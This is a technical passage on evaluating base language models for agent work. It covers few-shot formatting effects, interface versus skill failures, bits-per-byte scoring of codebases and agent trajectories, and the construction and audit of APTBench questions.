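*GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) directly compares agents with and without examples. It moves the facts from school mathematics problems into a searchable database, so an agent has to find them before it can calculate. The agent also has to write its final answer after four hash marks.

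With examples, all twelve models that could use the search tools followed the answer format every time. Without examples, the lowest rate was 82%. Accuracy nevertheless fell for seven models and rose for five. Four of the larger changes were:

| Model | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19% | 35% |

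The tests used only 100 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but the differences here are large enough to take seriously. GPT-5 made about 17 searches per problem with examples and 10 without, so the examples changed how it worked, not just how it wrote the answer. All twelve models could already follow instructions. Base models have more to gain from seeing the format, and the harm might be smaller for them. The experiment still shows that perfect formatting is poor evidence that the examples helped with the task.

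### What a solved run leaves out

A solved run shows the model what a turn looks like and one path to a solution. It can't include requirements that depend on the new task's context, because whoever wrote the example didn't know them.

In the pager bug, the agent had to discover that an empty search should still show one page. A solved run from another project could show an agent searching, opening a file, editing it and running the tests. If the base model imitates this routine, it will find the requirement through the failing test. The example gives the model a method for finding the requirement, but the model still has to read the failure correctly and work out a new formula.

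A model can learn more about recovering from mistakes when its examples include some. Verma and colleagues noticed that the ReAct examples for ALFWorld contained no invalid actions, so they inserted two, each followed by the game's reply that nothing happens. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23% to 50% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 28% to 43%, while the other two models changed by about three points. GPT-4's percentages are all consistent with a sample of about 30 games, so the size of its gain is uncertain. An improvement is plausible, because a model whose prompt contains only flawless runs has no pattern to continue when something goes wrong.

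The thoughts in the examples may contribute less than they seem to. When Verma and colleagues replaced them with a stock phrase unrelated to the task, Claude Opus's score dropped from 57% to 30%, but two of the GPT models changed by less than four points and GPT-4 improved. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a base model has picked up the reasoning in an example just because its own thoughts sound similar.

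### Copying the examples and repeating itself

Few-shot prompting works because the model continues patterns in its context, and it may continue the wrong ones. If the example run opened a file called `cart.py`, the model is more likely to try opening `cart.py` next, even though the shop with the pager bug may have no such file. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* documents a similar error on reasoning problems, where some responses answered a problem from the demonstrations instead of the one at the end of the prompt.

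In a long run, the model's own actions become part of the pattern too. If it has run the same search twice, a third identical search is a plausible continuation. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect with wrong answers, but here the repeated action may have been sensible the first time.

Yao and colleagues saw PaLM-540B get stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions when it answered questions by searching Wikipedia. They called this a frequent error of their method and suspected that it happened partly because the model always chose the most probable token. Random sampling gives the model some chance of leaving the loop but makes scores noisier.

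Post-trained models can also get stuck repeating failed actions. When Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs, they attributed 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures to this, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later reasoning model. Repetition in a base model's log is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave after post-training, which may remove most of the repetition.

### Failures of skill and failures of interface

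A base model can fail a task because it doesn't know what to do (a failure of skill) or because it doesn't express a workable action in the form the scaffold accepts (a failure of interface). Both give a final score of zero, so the evaluator has to read the logs to tell them apart.

One of METR's logs from davinci-002 shows both interface failures and a failure to make progress on the task. The scaffold reminded the model to put each command between a pair of tags in angle brackets, but the model replied with five lines such as `bash > touch test.txt`, none of them in the required tags. Writing five commands at once was also an interface failure, because the model could not see the result of one before writing the next. The commands themselves only create an empty file, pause for ten seconds, leave Python and submit, so a more forgiving scaffold probably wouldn't have made the run succeed.

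In the *GSM-Agent* tests, DeepSeek-R1 with examples put its final answer in the right place every time, but it made no searches and got every problem wrong. A formatting score would not detect this interface failure. Zhu and colleagues explain that the model uses a different format for tool calls.

Even rare unreadable turns matter in a long run. Qin, Huang and colleagues found that the scaffold could read 88.81% of their model's turns after the first training stage and 99.41% after the second. If a single unreadable turn ended the run, the compounding formula would give a 3% chance of getting through 30 turns after the first stage and an 84% chance after the second. That increase would be almost no evidence of whether the model could fix a bug.

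Changing only the format is a good way to measure how much of a score comes from the interface. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Qin, Huang and colleagues ran the same base models with different ways of writing actions and observations. Each run began from a short prefix of a run on the same task. Qwen3.5-35B solved 4% of the tasks when everything had to be in JSON and 33% with ordinary text and tagged actions. MiMo-V2.5 solved 15% and 42%. An evaluator would therefore conclude that MiMo was more than three times as good as Qwen if they used JSON, but less than a third better if they used the other format.

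A better interface eventually stops helping. After the second training stage, 97% of the tool calls by Qin, Huang and colleagues' model were valid, but only 36% of its runs produced a code change that could be applied, and 10% solved the task. After the third stage, 64% produced such a change and 27% solved the task. Nearly all the tool calls were already valid before the third stage, so most of this gain must have come from what the model did with its tools.

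Some signs in a log point clearly to one kind of failure, and others need a further check.

| What the log shows | Likely failure | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A sensible command in the wrong tags | Interface | Correct the tags by hand and let the run continue |
| Several actions at once, with invented results | Interface | Stop the model's output after the first action |
| Valid commands, but a wrong edit | Skill | Try another format and see whether the error remains |
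| The same valid command repeatedly | Either | Reject the repeat once and see what the model tries next |
| A submission without any edit | Either | See whether the model had already found the faulty code |

Qin, Huang and colleagues examined 300 runs per model and found that MiMo-V2.5 ended 34% of its runs without a code change, compared with 24% for Qwen3.5-35B. But when MiMo did produce a change, the change was correct 63% of the time, against 44% for Qwen. MiMo's empty runs often followed long or repetitive exploration, so accidental early submission doesn't fully explain them. The model had trouble moving from exploring to editing, and a clearer format might not fix that.

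Training can also fix a failure without showing which kind it was. On the Wikipedia questions, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM did worse with ReAct examples than with any of three simpler prompting methods. After Yao and colleagues fine-tuned them on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best of the four methods, and the 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompted version of PaLM-540B. The few-shot scores had badly understated what the smaller models could learn. But fine-tuning taught them both how to write a search and when to make one, so the comparison can't show how much each skill contributed to the improvement.

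## Scoring how well the model predicts real working text

An evaluator can measure the likelihood a model assigns to real working text, such as a company's source code, by scoring every token instead of a few answer options. The test works at any checkpoint, and at least three AI developers reported using it in 2026.

### From a codebase to bits per byte

The text should resemble what the agent will read and write at work, and the model must not have trained on it. Public code is often in the training data, and a model that has memorised a file predicts it almost perfectly even if it could not have written the program. Evaluators therefore look for private text, or text written after the model's developers collected their training data. Cursor used its own private codebase, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

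The evaluator sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens, as in option scoring, and reverses the sign. The result is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). A lower NLL means the model predicted the text better.

A codebase is usually too long for a model's context, so the evaluator moves a window along it. Suppose the window holds 32,000 tokens and advances 16,000 at a time. The evaluator scores every token in the first window, then only the second half of each later window, using the first half as context. Every token is scored once, and every token after the first 16,000 has at least 16,000 tokens of context. Cursor joined its files in alphabetical order and summed the NLL over a rolling window.

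The window's length affects the result. Code often repeats names, and a model predicts calls to a function more easily when the function's definition is still in the window. Every model in a comparison should therefore get about the same amount of preceding text.

The last step converts the total to bits per byte (BPB). With natural logarithms the NLL is in units called nats, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) turns nats into bits:

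BPB = NLL in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing by tokens instead can put the wrong model ahead. Take two invented models and the same 1,000 bytes of code.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| NLL per token | 0.90 nats | 1.10 nats |
| Total NLL | 225 nats | 220 nats |
| BPB | 0.325 | 0.317 |

Model B predicts the text as a whole slightly better. Model A looks better per token only because it splits the text into more pieces that are easier to predict. Perplexity, a commonly reported metric, is the exponential of the NLL per token (2.46 for A and 3.00 for B here), so it also makes A look better. Evaluators can safely compare total NLL if every model is scored on the same text, since dividing each total by the same number of bytes wouldn't change the ranking.

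### How Cursor chose a base for Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor published the three tests behind its decision to build its coding agent, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5. One measured the models' negative log-likelihood (NLL) on Cursor's codebase. The other two required the models to write.

FreshBench is a set of factual questions about programming. Cursor searched the runs of earlier Composer models for turns where the model had to read a library's source code or look something up on the web. Cursor then made those turns into questions and had a web-searching agent check the answers. The questions therefore focus on facts that earlier models lacked.

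In the state-tracking test, a model sees a file and a long series of edits and must write out the resulting file. An agent needs this ability late in a run, when it may have to track dozens of past edits. Cursor first tried counting exact matches but found that a single wrong character could change the result, so it instead measured the distance in characters between the model's version and the true file.

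| Model | FreshBench (higher is better) | State tracking (lower is better) | NLL of Cursor's codebase (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest NLL, 15% below Kimi's, and the best state tracking. Kimi led only on FreshBench, where it beat DeepSeek by 14 points. Cursor, which ran the test, still chose Kimi, citing its strong overall performance and practical considerations such as how efficiently it ran on Cursor's infrastructure.

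It is hard to tell whether Cursor chose the right model, because it didn't report giving the other two candidates the same training. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. Kimi beat GLM-5 on all three selection tests, but GLM-5 did better when Cursor ran both models as agents on CursorBench (where GLM-5 scored 42.7%), SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench. Those scores partly reflect post-training by the models' own developers, which Cursor was about to build on with its own. Still, they show that a model can be better at predicting a company's code but weaker as an agent in its released form.

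### Whether lower loss leads to a better agent

Cursor also tested how loss relates to later performance. It continued pre-training a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, for three lengths of time spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each of the three checkpoints then went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a small dataset and an identical reinforcement learning run. After a fixed number of steps, the checkpoints with lower loss earned higher reward.

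Giving every checkpoint the same post-training is the right design because it removes the biggest confounder in comparisons of released models. But there were only three checkpoints, which would fall into this order one time in six even if loss had nothing to do with reward. Cursor also plotted the loss after SFT, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether a score measured on the base model predicts reward.

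The checkpoint with the lowest loss had also trained the longest, so anything that improves with training would have correlated with reward. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) documents this problem in four models that control a robot arm. For each model, error on held-out data correlated with the logarithm of the number of training episodes at −0.95 to −0.99, and checkpoints with lower error succeeded more often. Among checkpoints trained on the same episodes, error and success were unrelated. Robot-control models differ greatly from language models, but training length could also explain the correlation in Cursor's three data points.

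The best evidence for the link comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pre-trained small language models on records of human games, fine-tuned them to reason in sequences of moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A puzzle has some of the structure of an agent task, because the model makes a move, the program adds the opponent's reply to the context, and one wrong move fails the whole puzzle.

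Across four model sizes and many lengths of pre-training, models with lower loss on held-out games had higher success rates after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree, had an absolute value of 0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at the largest. Loss predicted performance better after a lot of reinforcement learning than before any, which suggests that loss may be a better guide to a base model's potential than to its current behaviour.

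These results are much stronger than Cursor's, partly because model size and training length both varied. But the pre-training text and the final task were both chess. When Shen and colleagues tried the same analysis on 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model, loss again predicted the result, but all the checkpoints came from one training run, so loss and training length changed together. The chess models also struggled with lines longer than five moves, and five moves is short by the standards of a software agent.

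Other findings suggest that lower loss doesn't always predict better performance after further training. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that as SFT goes on, an eventual rise in validation loss is strongly correlated with improvement in the later reinforcement learning stage. If so, a team that picks the fine-tuned checkpoint with the lowest loss, the quantity in Cursor's plot, could stop SFT too early. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a study of robot training, cites earlier work in which language models with similar pre-training loss performed very differently after fine-tuning.

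A team can reasonably use loss to check whether more training on a given kind of data is still helping. There is much less support for using it to choose between models from different companies, which differ in their training data and design.

### DeepSeek's internal documents

DeepSeek (2026) used BPB to compare three of its base models in its September report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The text was internal documentation, private code and academic material from the company's daily work. V4.1-Flash had the lowest BPB on every set of text. DeepSeek reports that the model improved on the much larger V4-Pro by 5% to 10% on "held-out evaluations", which probably refers to this test.

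The comparison covered only DeepSeek's models because, as the company notes, outsiders can't run a perplexity test through a commercial model's interface. For the same reason, Cursor's table of base-model tests has FreshBench scores but no NLL for GPT-5.4 and several Claude models.

The BPB results were more uniform than the benchmark results in the same report. V4-Pro was 13 points ahead of V4.1-Flash on a test of factual recall and 6 points ahead on a test of long documents, while V4.1-Flash was slightly ahead on two coding tests. One possible reason is that V4.1-Flash trained on more recent code, including newly released libraries and frameworks. DeepSeek's engineers presumably use some of these, so V4.1-Flash may have had an advantage on their private code without having seen any of it. Knowing these libraries and frameworks would still help an agent, but a model could learn them without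 getting better at working through a task.

DeepSeek's earlier report on the V4 models (DeepSeek, 2026) evaluated base models only on benchmarks, so the BPB test was new. DeepSeek didn't compare the BPB results with agent scores.

Qin, Huang and colleagues cite the V4.1-Flash report as an example of using the likelihood of agent trajectories to predict agent ability. But DeepSeek's description of its text lists documents, code and academic material, with no recorded agent runs. The difference is important because a trajectory includes searches, failed tests and changes of plan as well as the finished work found in a codebase.

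### Scoring recorded agent runs

*IQuest-Q1* (IQuest Research, 2026), a report on a model for command-line work, provides the clearest example of trajectory scoring. The developers measured BPB on agent runs kept out of the training data, both during pre-training and during the later stage that added agent runs to the mix. They treat BPB as a fine-grained signal to use alongside tests of individual abilities, but they report no correlation between BPB and agent scores.

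An evaluator who scores trajectories has to decide whether to count the observations. In the 50,000 terminal runs used by Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, observations made up about 45% of the tokens. The formula they use for training also works as a score:

loss = −(sum of log P over action tokens + λ × sum of log P over observation tokens) / (number of action tokens + λ × number of observation tokens)

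With λ = 0, only the action tokens count, and with λ = 1, all action and observation tokens count equally. The observations stay in the context either way, so the model can always use information from earlier steps. *TrajLong* (2026) describes the usual way of scoring only the agent's text, which leaves out the system prompt, the user's request and the tool output. To compare models with different tokenizers, an evaluator would divide by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens.

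The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a trajectory has 5,500 bytes of actions and 4,500 bytes of observations, and two models score as follows.

| | Actions only | Observations only | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 BPB | 0.90 BPB | 0.625 BPB |
| Model B | 0.50 BPB | 0.70 BPB | 0.590 BPB |

Model A predicts the agent's actions better, but Model B scores higher on the whole trajectory because it predicts the results of those actions better.

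Scoring only the actions leaves out some observations that show whether a model understands what an action will do. In the pager bug, for example, a model that expected the test to fail would in effect have found the mistake before running the test. But an agent never has to write observations itself, and many are unpredictable, such as the contents of `pager.py` before it is opened for the first time.

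Zhang and colleagues found that this second kind of knowledge can affect later training. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same runs, one with the loss on actions only and the other with the loss on actions and observations. On a single attempt at each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the actions-only version solved 4.5% and the other solved 4.4%. After identical reinforcement learning, they solved 5.6% and 7.2%, respectively. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the version also trained on observations solved slightly fewer tasks on a single attempt but more with 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%).

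This study gives evaluators a reason to report scores for actions and observations separately. A single average would hide which one had changed, and an action score alone would miss a difference in observations that could matter later. The study doesn't establish that observation loss predicts agent scores, because it was about training and the gains were small.

Even the action score mixes several things, because an agent's turn usually contains a written thought as well as a command. *PG-SFT* (2026) points out that a turn's perplexity depends partly on how predictable its style is and doesn't separate out the decision to act. For example, a base model may assign low probability to "Let me start by understanding the problem" and high probability to the search command that follows.

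Fine-tuning experiments suggest that style can account for much of an improvement in loss. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured loss on 200 reference runs of a coding agent, then had several checkpoints write the first action. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote reports with headings. After training on 500 runs, it opened its turns the way the reference agent did, and after 1,000 its style was almost identical. Fine-tuning also raised the share of correct target files that the model mentioned from 57% to as much as 68%, but fine-tuned checkpoints with lower loss didn't consistently mention more of them.

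The same could happen during pre-training. If a developer adds runs from one agent to the training mix and then tests on other runs by the same agent, BPB will fall as the model learns that agent's habits. Testing on runs from several agents would make this easier to detect.

Yu and colleagues deal with the problem by scoring only one step. They take a successful run, use the task's tests to find the first step at which the solution passes, and measure the BPB of the action at that step. In the pager bug, that step would be the second edit. The model gets the failed test as context, and the score excludes the earlier greetings and file listings.

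They call this Decisive-Action BPB. They check their measures against agent scores after post-training, both by overall correlation and by testing whether a measure ranks pairs of checkpoints correctly. The second check is closer to what a data team needs, since a measure can correlate well across very different models and still fail to separate two similar ones.

The measure gives little credit for a different fix that would also pass, just as a question with one reference answer would. It also can't show whether the model would have reached the decisive step.

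### Why post-trained models score worse

Base models and finished agents can't be compared on one BPB scale, because post-training usually makes a model worse at predicting text that it didn't write.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared how well Llama 2 and OLMo base models and versions trained on human preferences predicted text from nine collections, including Wikipedia, recent news and conversations with chat assistants. The preference-trained versions were consistently worse, even on the conversations, which resemble what they had been trained to produce. Further training on the same text didn't close the gap.

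Li and colleagues found a likely reason in how these models spread their probability. When post-trained models continued their own text, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. Concentrating probability on one wording helps a model write a long, coherent answer, but it raises the NLL when the real text is worded differently. If a model gives 0.9 to its most likely token and 0.01 to the token an engineer actually wrote, the engineer's token adds 4.6 nats to the NLL. A less certain model that gave the engineer's token 0.10 would add only 2.3.

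These are older models, and reinforcement learning on programming tasks may have different effects from training on human preferences. Still, an effect in the same direction is plausible for agents. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on actions alone made a model better at terminal tasks but worse than its base version at predicting terminal output.

The effect also complicates comparisons between base models, since instruction data or agent runs in the pre-training mix could raise or lower BPB depending on the test text. Cursor's report doesn't specify whether the tested weights were from before or after post-training. If Kimi K2.5 had been through post-training and DeepSeek V3.2 hadn't, that might explain part of the 15% gap in NLL.

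### The model never acts

An average over a long text gives little weight to the few tokens that decide a task. Suppose that in the 1,000 bytes of code on which Models A and B differed by about 0.007 BPB, one token determines whether the program works. If a model's probability for that token falls from 50% to 5%, the model is a tenth as likely to write the correct program. But its NLL rises by only 2.3 nats, or 0.003 BPB, which is less than half the difference between A and B.

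The larger limitation, which also applies to scoring answer options, is that the evaluator supplies the whole history. The score therefore doesn't measure what the model would do when working through a task itself.

In the pager bug example, the finished codebase has the line with `max(1, ...)` near a test for empty searches, so a model might predict the line easily from that test. But the agent had to run the tests to learn of the requirement. Scoring the agent's trajectory puts the failed test back into the context, but every model then sees it, including one that would have submitted the first edit without running anything.

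## Turning recorded agent runs into questions

An evaluator can also cut a recorded run off partway and test whether the model knows what to do next. The score then depends on particular decisions instead of every word in the run, and the base model still doesn't have to operate a scaffold. Qin, Xi and colleagues built *APTBench* this way and released it in October 2025. It has 3,727 questions on software and 2,255 on web research.

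### From a run to a question

The construction goes as follows:

1. Collect runs that solved their task. For issue fixing, Qin, Xi and colleagues used SWE-smith, a public set of agent runs. For research, they ran agents on difficult web questions, discarded runs with wrong answers, and had people check that each remaining answer followed from what the agent had found.
2. Cut the run after some step T. The task and everything up to that point become the context.
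3. Decide what to ask for: the next plan, the next action, or a skill particular to the task, such as finding the faulty code.
4. Take the right answer from the record, usually from step T+1.
5. If the answer is short and definite, have the model write it. If several answers could be good, offer the recorded one among wrong options.
6. Have people check the questions.
7. Test the base model, usually with three solved examples in front of each question.

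In the planning questions on issue fixing, the wrong options are plans from later steps of the same run. For most other questions, a language model or a simple rule makes the wrong options by altering the right answer, for example reordering a setup plan, dropping an essential step or adding a harmful one. In a research question, a wrong option might end the task too early or repeat a search that has already succeeded. The developers told the language model to avoid options that might also be right and wording that reveals the flaw, such as calling a page irrelevant.

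Multiple-choice prompts end with an open bracket, as in "The correct next step plan is (", so that the natural continuation is an option letter. The model always outputs its most probable token, so this method is close to the letter format of likelihood scoring.

### A plan and a command from the pager bug

Suppose an evaluator cuts the pager run after step 4. The context contains the customer's report, the search, the opened file, the first edit and the failed test. A planning question could offer these options:

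- (A) I need to run the tests again to see if the fix works.
- (B) I need to return one page when a search has no results.
- (C) All the tests pass, so I can submit the fix.

The answer is B. A and C are plans from later in the run, when they made sense. To reject C, the model only has to notice that a test has just failed. To reject A, it has to notice that nothing has changed since that test. Option B also states the requirement, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the error message.

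For a command question, the evaluator could cut the run after the second edit. The prompt would list the available tools and end with "The next command:". If the recorded agent ran `pytest tests/test_pager.py`, the model would get credit only for that exact command, and not for `python -m pytest tests/test_pager.py`, which normally runs the same tests.

### What the benchmark contains

Many of the questions don't come from agent runs, as the third column shows.

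| Task | The model must | Source of the right answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a repository | choose an overall plan | README file | 437 |
| | write the next command | README file | 1,084 |
| | choose a remedy for an error | GitHub discussion | 147 |
| Fixing an issue | choose the next plan | agent run | 243 |
| | write the next command | agent run | 241 |
| | choose the faulty code | developers' patch | 283 |
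| | choose a fix | developers' patch | 232 |
| | choose a test that reproduces the bug | developers' test | 1,060 |
| Research with a short answer | choose the next step | agent run | 1,031 |
| | write the final answer | agent run | 350 |
| Research with a report | choose a plan | existing dataset | 298 |
| | choose the best report | commercial research agents | 214 |
| | choose the statements a web page supports | commercial research agents | 362 |

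Only 484 (13%) of the software questions continue a recorded agent run. The 1,084 setup-command questions come from READMEs, which the developers treat as records of what a person would do to set up the software. But a README lists commands without their results, so these questions show the model a plan and the earlier commands but no observations. They test whether the model knows a normal installation sequence more than whether it can respond to feedback.

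Setup-command questions take fewer than 4,000 tokens, while the plan and command questions on issue fixing take 32,000 to 128,000. The solved examples make the prompts longer, and the evaluation program shortens any prompt that exceeds a model's limit.

The developers score multiple-choice questions by accuracy and commands by exact match. For short research answers, they report both exact match and ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. One reference answer is "Saratov State Agrarian University". A model that wrote "Saratov State Vavilov Agrarian University", a form of the name that appears in the search results, would fail exact match but get a high ROUGE-1 score.

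### Results by model

Qin, Xi and colleagues tested 14 base models. The software average weights eight tasks equally, two of which are shown separately below because they strongly affect the ranking.

| Base model | Software average | Choosing a fix | Next command in issue fixing | Research average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.3% | 25.4% | 17.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8% | 25.9% | 22.8% | 40.5% |
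| Qwen3-8B | 41.6% | 25.4% | 27.8% | 42.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 41.9% | 32.3% | 27.0% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 40.3% | 37.1% | 0.0% | 58.6% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 49.9% | 34.9% | 28.2% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.0% | 44.0% | 28.6% | 66.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 52.6% | 66.0% | 30.3% | 53.1% |

The developers conclude from the jump in scores between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B that agent ability emerges above a certain size, but the smaller model may just be bad at multiple-choice questions. It trailed Qwen3-4B by 36 points in choosing setup plans and by 45 in choosing remedies for errors, but by only 12 in writing setup commands and 5 in writing issue-fixing commands. Two other models with about 3 billion parameters scored close to Qwen3-1.7B, so size alone doesn't explain the jump.

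Kimi K2 leads in software only because of one task, choosing a fix. Without those questions, it would average 50.6%, behind both DeepSeek-V3.1 (50.9%) and Seed-OSS-36B (52.1%). The right options in that task are the real patches from SWE-bench Lite, a public benchmark, so some models may have seen them in training. People wrote the right patches and language models wrote the wrong ones, so a model might also recognise the right one by its style.

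### How well the scores predict agent results

Qin, Xi and colleagues compared base models' scores with the same models' SWE-bench Verified scores after post-training. They report strong positive correlations for both the software and research questions, much stronger than for general benchmarks.

Yu and colleagues later repeated the comparison on ten base models, eight of which weren't in the original study. Besides the rank correlation, the table gives the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

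| Questions | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Software average | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Research average | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Setup: overall plan | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Setup: next command | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Setup: remedy for an error | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Issue fixing: next plan | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Issue fixing: choosing a fix | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Issue fixing: faulty code | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Issue fixing: choosing a test | 0.43 | 0.32 |
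| Issue fixing: next command | 0.39 | 0.23 |

This is good evidence for the averages because it comes from another company and mostly newer models. But with only ten models, a rough 95% interval for the software average's Pearson correlation is 0.77 to 0.99.

Among the individual tasks, writing the next command while fixing an issue most resembles what an agent does on SWE-bench Verified, yet it has the weakest correlation. Scores on the research questions also predict software repair at least as well as scores on the software questions do. Much of the score therefore probably reflects a model's general ability. That is enough to rank very different models, but a team that wants to know whether new training data has improved software repair in particular needs a more specific measure.

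Exact-match scoring may explain part of the weak result for commands. In issue fixing, the next action may be an edit, which would require the model to reproduce the recorded agent's new code exactly. Setup commands leave less room for variation, and the developers removed those longer than 20 tokens.

### GLM-4.5 and the zero

GLM-4.5 scored 0.00% on the 241 next-command questions in issue fixing, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 26.97%. This one task makes the smaller model look better on average across all eight software tasks, where GLM-4.5-Air scored 41.85% and GLM-4.5 scored 40.27%. Across the other seven tasks, GLM-4.5 averaged higher, at 46.03% compared with 43.97%.

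GLM-4.5 can almost certainly write commands, despite the zero. It scored 43.17% on setup commands, the highest of all 14 models, and even Qwen3-1.7B got 17.84% of the issue-fixing commands right. When Qin, Huang and colleagues later ran the GLM-4.5 base model as an agent, it solved 16% of SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold and 20% with another, which it couldn't have done without writing hundreds of usable commands.

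*APTBench* doesn't explain the score of zero. The model may have wrapped each command in extra text, or the evaluation program may have mishandled the long prompts. GLM-4.5 also did worse than GLM-4.5-Air on the equally long planning questions, which is consistent with the second explanation. Reading a few of the 241 answers would probably show which happened. A team that looked only at the average could have rejected the better base model because of a fault in the test.

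GLM-4.5's zero may also partly explain another of the developers' findings, that the correlation with SWE-bench Verified rises when they leave out the longest questions. For software, those are the planning and command questions in issue fixing, so leaving them out also removes the zero. The developers suggest that some models handle long contexts poorly, and this probably matters too, because the correlation also rose for the research questions, where no model had a comparable zero. Even so, in the later comparison by Yu and colleagues, the long planning questions predicted agent scores well but the long command questions didn't, so removing every long question would discard a useful task along with a poor one.

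### Questions without one right answer

In the test-choosing task, all 14 models scored between 21% and 29%. Qin, Xi and colleagues don't state the number of options, but the models' mean of 26% suggests four, as in the questions on faulty code. Guessing would then give 25%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points over 1,060 questions. The best score, 29.15%, is only a little better than guessing. This task makes up one-eighth of the software average, so that part of the average is close to noise.

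Yu and colleagues found a possible reason. They audited 1,682 of the multiple-choice software questions with an automated review, which ran code and inspected repositories where necessary. The review classified 43% of them as invalid because the marked answer was wrong or another option was also right.

| Task | Questions audited | Judged invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a fix | 232 | 27% |
| Next plan in issue fixing | 243 | 33% |
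| Choosing a test | 1,060 | 43% |
| Remedy for an error | 147 | 90% |

In one planning question, options A and C are both "I need to run the script again", but only A counts as correct. Such duplicates are likely because agents often rerun a script and the wrong options come from later in the same run. In a question about errors, a user asks how someone processed a dataset called SceneNN, and the answer marked correct is to reinstall an unrelated package.

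The audit's automated review can misjudge a question, and Yu and colleagues had a reason to look for errors because they were presenting a rival test. But their two examples are clear errors that the human check in step 6 should have caught.

The error questions still predict agent scores, which is puzzling because nine in ten were judged invalid in the audit. Kimi K2 chose the marked answer on 86% of them, and the task's correlation with SWE-bench Verified was 0.87. The way the developers made the wrong options could explain this. Suppose the marked answer is to create an environment, activate it and install the requirements. One wrong option activates the environment before creating it, another leaves out the installation, and a third deletes the environment halfway through. A model can pick the only sensible procedure without reading the user's problem, and would be marked correct even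 if the procedure had nothing to do with it.

A second clue in such a set is that the right option tends to have the most in common with the others, because each wrong option is an altered copy of it. An evaluator can measure the effect of both clues by showing the model only the options, without the context. If accuracy stays well above chance, the questions measure something other than the ability to continue a run.

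### Training on similar runs

Qin, Xi and colleagues note that their method could also produce training data on a large scale. Their laboratory, Tencent's Youtu Lab, has since trained a small model on similar agent runs. The model, described in *Youtu-LLM* (2025), has about 2 billion parameters, and its pre-training text included 200 billion tokens of these runs. The runs extend the approach from software and research to mathematics and general tool use.

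Mathematics has no environment to send back observations, so the developers built an agent that plans, carries out a step and evaluates it. They divided mathematical reasoning into 11 basic abilities, such as applying a theorem or diagnosing an error, and assigned each to one of these three stages. After filtering for correct answers and good reasoning, they kept about 1.4 million runs. The developers report that the finished model clearly outperforms others of its size on agent tasks.

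A high *APTBench* score from a model trained this way would be hard to interpret. The model's training text and the test questions come from the same laboratory and share a structure of plans, actions and feedback, so familiarity could raise the score just as it can lower BPB. Agent scores after post-training would help show whether the model had also become better at agent work.

### Wrong options that fail the tests

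Yu and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity by using a task's tests to identify wrong options. Their Patch MCQ (multiple-choice question) uses the same step of a successful run as their Decisive-Action BPB. The right option is the action the recorded agent took at that step. They get the wrong options by having other post-trained models propose actions at that step, applying each proposal to the code, and keeping those that fail the tests.

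For the second edit in the pager bug, the options might be:

| Option | Result |
|---|---|
| `max(1, (total + per_page - 1) // per_page)` | passes |
| `(total + per_page) // per_page` | gives 3 pages for 20 results |
| `max(1, total // per_page)` | gives 2 pages for 25 results |
| `max(0, (total + per_page - 1) // per_page)` | gives 0 pages for no results |

All four options look reasonable, and the model has to work through the cases to tell them apart. Yu and colleagues also balanced the 756 questions they built from DeepSWE, another benchmark of software tasks, so that always choosing the longest option would score exactly 25%. They presented each question four times with the options rotated and averaged the probabilities to cancel any preference for a particular letter.

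The ten base models scored between 29% and 51% when they wrote up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before choosing among lettered options. When Yu and colleagues instead scored each option separately by its likelihood per byte, the models averaged 27%, barely above guessing. The likelihood scores therefore greatly understated how well these models could compare lettered options.

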